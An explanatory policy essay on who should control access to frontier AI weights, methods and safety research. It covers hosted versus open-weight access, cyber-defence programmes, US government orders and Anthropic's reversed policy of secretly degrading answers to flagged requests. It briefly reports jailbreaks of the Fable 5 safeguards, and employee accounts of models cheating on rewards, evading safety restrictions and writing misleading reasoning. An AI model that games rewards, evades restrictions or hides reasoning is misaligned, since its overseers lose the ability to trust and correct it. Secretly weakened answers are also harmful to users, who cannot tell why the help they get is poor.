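# Who should control access to frontier AI training methods, model weights and safety research

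## What can be withheld and how access is given

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Their engineers collect very large amounts of text and other data, write code that defines the model's structure, and run that code on specialised chips to train the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its data well. Further training makes the model useful and teaches it to refuse some requests. Leading models each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey of the science (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

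Each step of developing frontier AI produces something that a company can share or keep. Academic researchers and programmers have strong traditions of publishing their work, which early AI researchers largely followed. The leading companies now keep much of what they produce and choose who gets the rest. In 2026 the US government also began restricting access, when Commerce officials applied limits resembling export controls to the most advanced models, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*. A trained model, a training recipe and an engineer's experience spread in very different ways, although people who argue over these decisions often speak of "the model" or "the technology".

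### Seven things a developer can withhold

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the components of a model and what each lets a recipient do. According to the paper, weights alone are useless, but anyone who also has the architecture (the code that specifies the model's structure) can run the model or fine-tune it with very little computing power. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples, which can add abilities or remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

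Running a model whose weights are public costs little compared with training one, but it can still be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta gives away, cost at least $200,000, not including servers, though users can rent the machines instead. Nobody can recall weights after a public release. A website can remove the files, which stops casual seekers, but copies already downloaded keep working, and the developer cannot make the people who have them install a fix.

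Training data lets a recipient study what went into a model and, with the architecture and training code, train one. The files are large but manageable. The Pile, a public collection of text used to train many models, takes up about 1.3 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Here too, a developer can stop offering the data but cannot retrieve copies that others already have.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting, distinguishes between code for preparing data, training a model, fine-tuning it and running it. A team with the training code, the data and enough chips can rebuild the model from scratch, while the code for running a model is of no use without its weights. Published code is as hard to recall as published data.

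Written methods include research papers, internal notes and the settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the number of layers in the model. Finding good settings takes many expensive trial runs. A team that receives them can skip the search and get a better model with the same amount of computing, as Seger and colleagues point out. Once a method is out, readers cannot unlearn it and trade secret law no longer protects it, because that law excludes information that people already know or can readily find out, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

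A team's know-how consists of written methods and practical skill. Practical skill is what engineers have learned by doing the work and have not written down, perhaps because they cannot. Seger and colleagues say it is often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. Economists who study such "tacit" knowledge in general find that written instructions usually depend on it. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people acquire it by working beside someone more experienced, and nobody can seize it from the person who has it. Skill therefore spreads slowly, through hiring and apprenticeship. An employer cannot reclaim it when an engineer leaves because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience.

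Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do. Its findings can include test results, training techniques and descriptions of tricks that defeat a model's refusals. Such a description is dual-use, because another developer can use it to repair its own model and an attacker can use it to break one. Developers cannot recall a published finding, but they can sometimes make it obsolete by repairing a model that runs on their own servers. Seger and colleagues warn that such repairs are often neither straightforward nor easy to put in place.

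The last item is help from the model itself. A customer can get working code or an analysis of an experiment from a model without receiving any of the other six items. The developer can refuse a category of request, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it limited its newest models' help with building other frontier models (policy quoted in Willison, 2026). It can also close accounts, as Anthropic did with a group of biologists who had hidden where they were and what they were working on, although it could not tell whether they meant harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The developer cannot take back answers a user already has, and someone who collects enough of them can train another model on them to copy the first one's abilities, a technique called distillation.

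### Non-rival and excludable goods

Two terms from economics explain why most of these things are so easy to spread and why companies guard them so closely. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can stop others from using it. A loaf of bread is rival because once someone eats it, nobody else can. The recipe is non-rival because a second baker can use it while the first still has it. It is also excludable while it stays in a locked drawer, but not after a newspaper prints it.

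Weights, data, code, written methods and safety findings can be copied while the original holder keeps them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, a competitor who steals a model's weights can reuse them at negligible marginal cost, and the original developer keeps the file but loses its advantage. Chips and expert time can't be copied this way. A chip that is busy with one person's request cannot serve another's, and an engineer can train only so many newcomers at once.

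Trade secrecy is the usual legal means of withholding algorithms and source code. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that outsiders cannot tell whether code deserves this protection without seeing it, so most companies simply assert that it does. Employment contracts, computer security and government rules also restrict access. Scarcity is institutionally produced when it results from law, contract, secrecy or policy rather than from the nature or cost of the thing itself. Whether this describes frontier AI is disputed, since chips and experienced people would be scarce even if every company published everything.

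### Degrees of access

Developers usually have options between sharing everything and sharing nothing. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits the decision into parts. Model aspects are the things a developer might share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. Access styles are what a recipient may do with an aspect: sample from the model (send it inputs and collect the outputs), inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it. Access groups are the recipients, from the company's own staff to the general public.

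A developer can give different groups different kinds of access to the same model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, give the example of a company that shares its weights with a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and offers everyone else a chat window. They call the whole set of permissions an access regime.

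The table follows the levels that Bengio and colleagues set out, with a column added on whether the developer can take the access back.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
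| Hosted programming interface | Send requests from other software and build products on the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model without receiving its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
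| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | | No |

The main division among forms of access is whether users get a copy of the weights. With hosted access, they use the model through the developer's servers without a copy, so the developer can monitor what they do and block them at any time. Once users have the weights, the developer has to rely on their goodwill or on the courts to limit how they use the model. Most open-weight models are not open source, though they are often called that. Meta, for instance, publishes Llama's weights without the training code and under a restrictive licence.

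Hosted access can include more than a chat window. *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own servers, control what each user may do with them, and give approved researchers access to more of the model if they agree not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Vetted access requires a person or organisation to pass a check first.

What an outside tester can find out depends on how deep the access goes. Sampling shows how a model behaves. Fine-tuning reveals more of what it could do, including what a user might get from it after disabling the safeguards, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). Inspecting the internal computations may show why it behaves as it does, though the methods for this were at an early stage when that paper appeared. For high-stakes questions, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box"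 access, which covers training data, source code, logs and versions of the model without the usual refusals. Most outsiders can only sample, and only at the developer's discretion. The exceptions include the US and British government testing institutes and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research.

Testers with access to a model may still learn little if they lack information about it or enough time to test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats both as separate matters from access itself. Access can also reveal more than intended. Kembery and colleagues note that users may be able to extract information about one component of a model through their access to another.

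### From open publication to selective release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages to continue text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation or spam, so it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It published a research paper and a much smaller model. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

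OpenAI then released the model in stages: the version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four universities and institutes studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and partners could use the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Meanwhile, students replicated the model. One in Munich decided not to publish the result, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible.

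Opinion was split, and the online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse" by November. They had watched public forums, where some people talked about misusing GPT-2 but showed little ability to do it. They admitted that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to spot. We can't tell from this whether the delay prevented any harm, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

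OpenAI released the May version partly on the grounds that many others could already train something similar. That is a judgement about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it, and this reasoning continued to be used after the episode. Staging also depends on keeping the later stages secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

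OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and the details of how it was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how the data set was constructed, and the training method. It cited both competition and safety as reasons, whereas the GPT-2 announcement had cited only misuse. The report set no timetable for publishing the missing details, though OpenAI planned to show further details to some third parties.

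OpenAI was quite selective about which details of GPT-4's training it published. It described how it had predicted the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. It also gave the form of the equation, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C the computing power. But OpenAI set GPT-4's computing power to 1 on the graph, so readers can see that the prediction worked without learning how much computing power the company used.

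OpenAI's disclosures have since become more scattered. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI published a long research paper with GPT-3 but documents the GPT-5 series across safety reports, launch posts and web pages. But in August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2, while still withholding the weights of other models.

### Four answers to who decides

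A small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, largely in private, when Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, asked who should take part in them and with what authority. People now give four main answers:

- Developers should decide, because they know their models best and can change hosted access quickly when something goes wrong.
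- Security agencies should decide, because the most capable models bear on national security and governments have intelligence about threats that companies lack.
- Nobody should act as gatekeeper, because open publication speeds up research, lets outsiders find flaws and keeps a few organisations from controlling the technology.
- A public process should decide, meaning a procedure with published rules that answers to citizens, such as a statute, an independent agency or a citizens' assembly, because the consequences fall on people who have no seat in a company or a security agency.

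## The case for letting developers decide

Developers already make most decisions about access, and they give several reasons for keeping it that way. They know a model better than anyone else at the time of its release decision. They can change the rules for hosted access within hours. They paid for the work, own it, and are accountable for any harm it causes. They also don't want to speed up rivals with weaker safeguards.

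In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic (2026) described its tests in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Its own staff ran most of the tests, though outside groups such as METR also took part. Anthropic concluded, partly from its staff's extensive use of the model before release, that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers. An outside agency would struggle to get that experience. But a developer can know a model better than anyone else does and still be unsure what it can do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models.

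Some problems are found only after release, and a developer can respond quickly by tightening hosted access without waiting for a new law or a regulator's ruling.

Ownership lets a developer set conditions by contract. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, a restriction the company calls standard across the industry, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. But a contract mainly restrains people who intend to keep it, and a developer may never learn who has broken it, so Anthropic also enforces the ban by technical means.

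The claim that developers answer for harm is weaker. A company whose model helps an attacker can lose customers and investors, which gives it a reason to be careful. But wanting to show investors fast growth gives it a reason to release models sooner. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the two companies, which were both preparing to go public, as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, and a large cyberattack could cost other people far more than that.

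Concern about less careful rivals gives developers a safety reason to refuse access even to people who mean no harm. AI models now help to build the next generation of models, so a developer with weak safeguards may reach dangerous capabilities sooner if it uses the best available model. In a February 2026 risk report, quoted in the system card, Anthropic worried about speeding up others who would build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added in the system card that it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

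Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why it won't stop frontier development on its own. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause it. But it wants any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide, so that the "least cautious" developers don't get a chance to catch up.

### Two programmes for cyber defence

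On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

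Anthropic's stated reason was that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. An attacker could have used such flaws, but the maintainers heard about them first and fixed them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

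Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, of which 75 had been fixed, and some maintainers asked it to slow down to give them more time. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Even so, a head start in finding flaws helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws before attackers find them.

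On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Before expanding, Anthropic worked with the US government, the security industry and existing partners.

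About 200 organisations were then in the programme or about to join it. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect makes sense when places are few, but it leaves out most of those who need the tools.

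Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. In October it instead expanded its own Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access for security professionals, and said that Glasswing members would move into one of them.

OpenAI presented its own programme, Daybreak, as more open. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes the company as saying that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify. When Daybreak began in May 2026, the access scheme behind it had already grown to thousands of people and organisations, including Cisco, Oracle, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

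In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including developing working attacks to test a system.

The tiers differ a great deal in practice. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. The special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2% with Daybreak Blue, so Blue approval makes little difference to the most sensitive requests.

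OpenAI judges applications by the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses and other organisations can apply for Red, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee a place. OpenAI also monitors use and requires users to attest that their work is lawful and authorised. OpenAI admits far more people than Glasswing did, but it still decides who counts as a legitimate defender.

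### The Fable 5 safeguard on AI development

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class that it offered to the public, and said it now had safeguards robust enough for such a release. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards.

Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that flag requests on certain topics. Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards in a few hours and, within a few days, came close to a method that would work on any request.

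Some of the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Others flagged attempts at distillation and requests for help with building frontier models. Section 1.5 of the system card gives three examples of frontier development work that can trigger the safeguard:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares data and runs the first and largest stage of training
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the work over many chips
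- designing accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

Anthropic says the classifiers target frontier work narrowly and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

In the first version, Fable 5 would still have answered a flagged request, but less well, and the user would not have known. Other safeguards openly passed flagged requests to an older model. According to the original text, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic could alter the request before the model read it, or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also apply a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

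Researchers objected within hours, many of them mainly to the secrecy. An engineer who gets a poor answer from a model normally assumes the model made a mistake or the question was unclear. If the developer may have weakened the answer on purpose, the engineer can't tell why it is poor and may waste days on bad advice. People whose requests never triggered the safeguard would have the same doubt, so the 0.03% estimate understates how many users the policy could affect.

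Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company revised section 1.5 of the system card on 11 June. Under the revised version, the website and apps pass a flagged request to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and tell the user. Developers using Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer automatically.

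Anthropic gave a technical reason for the secrecy. People who can see a safeguard trigger can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests. Anthropic said that an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms (statement in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A spokesperson acknowledged that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests (*Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The 0.03% estimate therefore applies only to the first version, and the revised section 1.5 gives no new figure.

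The episode supports the claim that developers can act quickly. It also shows that a developer that knows its model in detail can badly misjudge its users. The safeguard itself stayed in place after the reversal, until a US government order took Fable 5 offline.

### Objections and replies

Many critics suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the secret safeguard strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic didn't settle the matter, because it gave several explanations. The system card cites the danger of speeding up less careful developers, and also notes that the terms of service already ban competing models, an ordinary commercial restriction. A spokesperson then told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protect an American lead over foreign adversaries,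 for instance by refusing to help optimise their chips.

All of these reasons could be sincere, and they all support the same action. Transformer quotes an X user who said that, from outside, steps a company takes out of real concern for safety often look exactly like steps to entrench its power. Anthropic did bear some costs by keeping Mythos-class models off the public market for about two months and offering defenders free use.

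But a developer also benefits from keeping its best model in-house. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, saying that the company's model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. It had raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. Transformer concludes that the company's motives should not decide the question and that people should ask who gets to make such decisions, which is the starting point of the case for a public process.

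Another objection is that people whom a developer refuses have nowhere to appeal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the safeguard would hinder academic research. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that it would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that the restrictions do not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work, and promised to reduce false alarms.

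With the visible safeguard, users at least know that they have hit a limit and can reword the request or use another model. Neither section 1.5 nor OpenAI's guide for Daybreak applicants describes a way to appeal, though OpenAI invites approved users to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request. In June, public protest served as an appeal and succeeded within a day because prominent researchers and a former White House adviser joined in. A small security firm that fails to get into Daybreak is unlikely to attract as much attention.

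Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had its policy backwards, because using its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so both advanced the frontier and widened the company's lead. He proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work and that everyone else have access to it, which he said would "by definition" keep the frontier from advancing.

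That doesn't quite follow, because a second laboratory could use the best model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop too, so the proposal works only if every laboratory that takes the lead accepts it. It would, however, stop a leader from using its own model to pull further ahead, which was Howard's other concern. Anthropic's refusal to pause on its own implies the reply that if a careful leader holds back, a less careful developer may take its place.

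Which policy is safer therefore depends partly on whether one company with a long lead is more dangerous than several close competitors with uneven safeguards. It also depends on whether the leader is more careful than its competitors, and under selective access the leader judges that itself.

Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 was not dramatically accelerating AI research, since the company had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. It still thought the model helpful enough to restrict others' use of it for frontier development. These judgements are compatible, because a model can help rivals without doubling anyone's pace. But the danger behind the restriction is smaller and less certain than talk of runaway AI progress might suggest.

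### Models that developers keep for themselves

By August 2026 both companies were using models that outsiders could not use. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models that it trains and never intends to release.

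OpenAI set the safety rules for its model Astra, judged whether the model had reached their thresholds and decided how to respond. It slowed Astra's release because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It would still release the model broadly, but only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first.

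In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

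The sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models show less of it and sometimes write a misleading version. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of the people who worked on these models share the concern.

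One proposal is for companies to keep the full models in-house and offer outsiders only narrow applications, which Business Today describes as products for business, science and mathematics. A customer might get a checked proof or a data analysis without being able to ask the model for anything else. Something similar already exists in security. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Check Point uses OpenAI's cyber models in its own platform to identify serious risks and speed up protection.

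Narrow applications would make it harder for customers to misuse a model, but they would do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Mills links unreleased models to several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point in reply to the staff concerns: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

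The staff accounts also complicate the claim that developers know best. The people who know a model best are often researchers, but executives have the final say over its release. Several of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, and employees of more than one company thought their leaders no longer understood how severe the risks were. If a company released only narrow applications, its own researchers could also use the full model to build the next one, while outside researchers could not.

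## The case for letting security agencies decide

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a foreign spy service break into it. Judging who should have such a model is easier if you know which groups are planning attacks, which networks they have already entered, and which applicants secretly work for someone else. Intelligence agencies collect this information but classify much of it, so they can't simply hand it to a company that is choosing its customers.

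Companies also can't weigh risks to a whole country. A developer would bear only part of the harm from a large cyberattack, and it has no authority to trade the safety of the power grid against sales or scientific progress. A government can also bind every developer in its territory. One of Anthropic's reasons for not holding back alone is that less careful competitors would catch up. Binding every domestic developer would weaken that reason, although it wouldn't restrain competitors abroad.

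Governments already review other dual-use technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the new US approach to frontier models to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. De Mooy (2026), a critic of US practice, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that it is reasonable in principle for a government to review the security of frontier models before release.

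### The non-proliferation argument

One version of this case appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rival states worked together during the Cold War to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, because a terrorist group with a bomb would have threatened them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to give small groups abilities that only states used to have, such as engineering a dangerous virus or disabling a power grid. Defenders may need months to develop a vaccine or update a utility's old software, so they argue that it is safer to keep the means of attack from such groups.

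Their policy has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, developers would protect weights and research from theft, and models would have safeguards so that a terrorist couldn't get the same help just by asking. The parts depend on one another, since safeguards are of little use once a thief has the weights.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for chips than for model weights, because a kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, while a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone. Frontier models also have far more legitimate users than bomb materials do, so a government that can keep almost everyone away from plutonium without doing much harm would take tools from defenders and scientists if it restricted the best AI model in the same way.

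The non-proliferation argument is therefore strongest as a reason to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and hostile states. It isn't enough to decide which banks, hospitals or allied researchers should get them first, which was the subject of many US government decisions in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House was influencing access before it had a formal policy. Around the end of April 2026, it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June, after working with the government.

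On the same day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models with the following elements:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
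- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

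Trump had dropped a similar order with a 90-day review 12 days earlier over concerns that it could slow innovation. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. That is plausible for developers that would have spent the time on their own tests anyway.

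The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if large developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models on federal systems also gives attackers a new target. The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful in making biological weapons, one of the main dangers that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

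The agencies also have interests of their own. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it can lose access to a foreign network when a defender finds and fixes a flaw. An agency that helps choose who gets a model for finding flaws therefore has a conflict of interest, as a developer does when it restricts its competitors.

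### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict two models it had released three days earlier. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

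The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports Sacks's account of the government's side, which was that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

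Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later compared Fable 5 with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

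Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that "pretty much nobody" in the industry believed the action had a factual basis. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to express concern about the government's actions, according to The National.

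If these accounts are right, the behaviour that Amazon demonstrated added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The government may still have been right to worry. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is much better at finding flaws than its public rivals, so it matters whether the same trick would have worked on harder and more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says it would not, though the UK's AI Security Institute had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a few hours by other means. Officials may have had more evidence than Amazon's report, but the letter gave no details of their concern.

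#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

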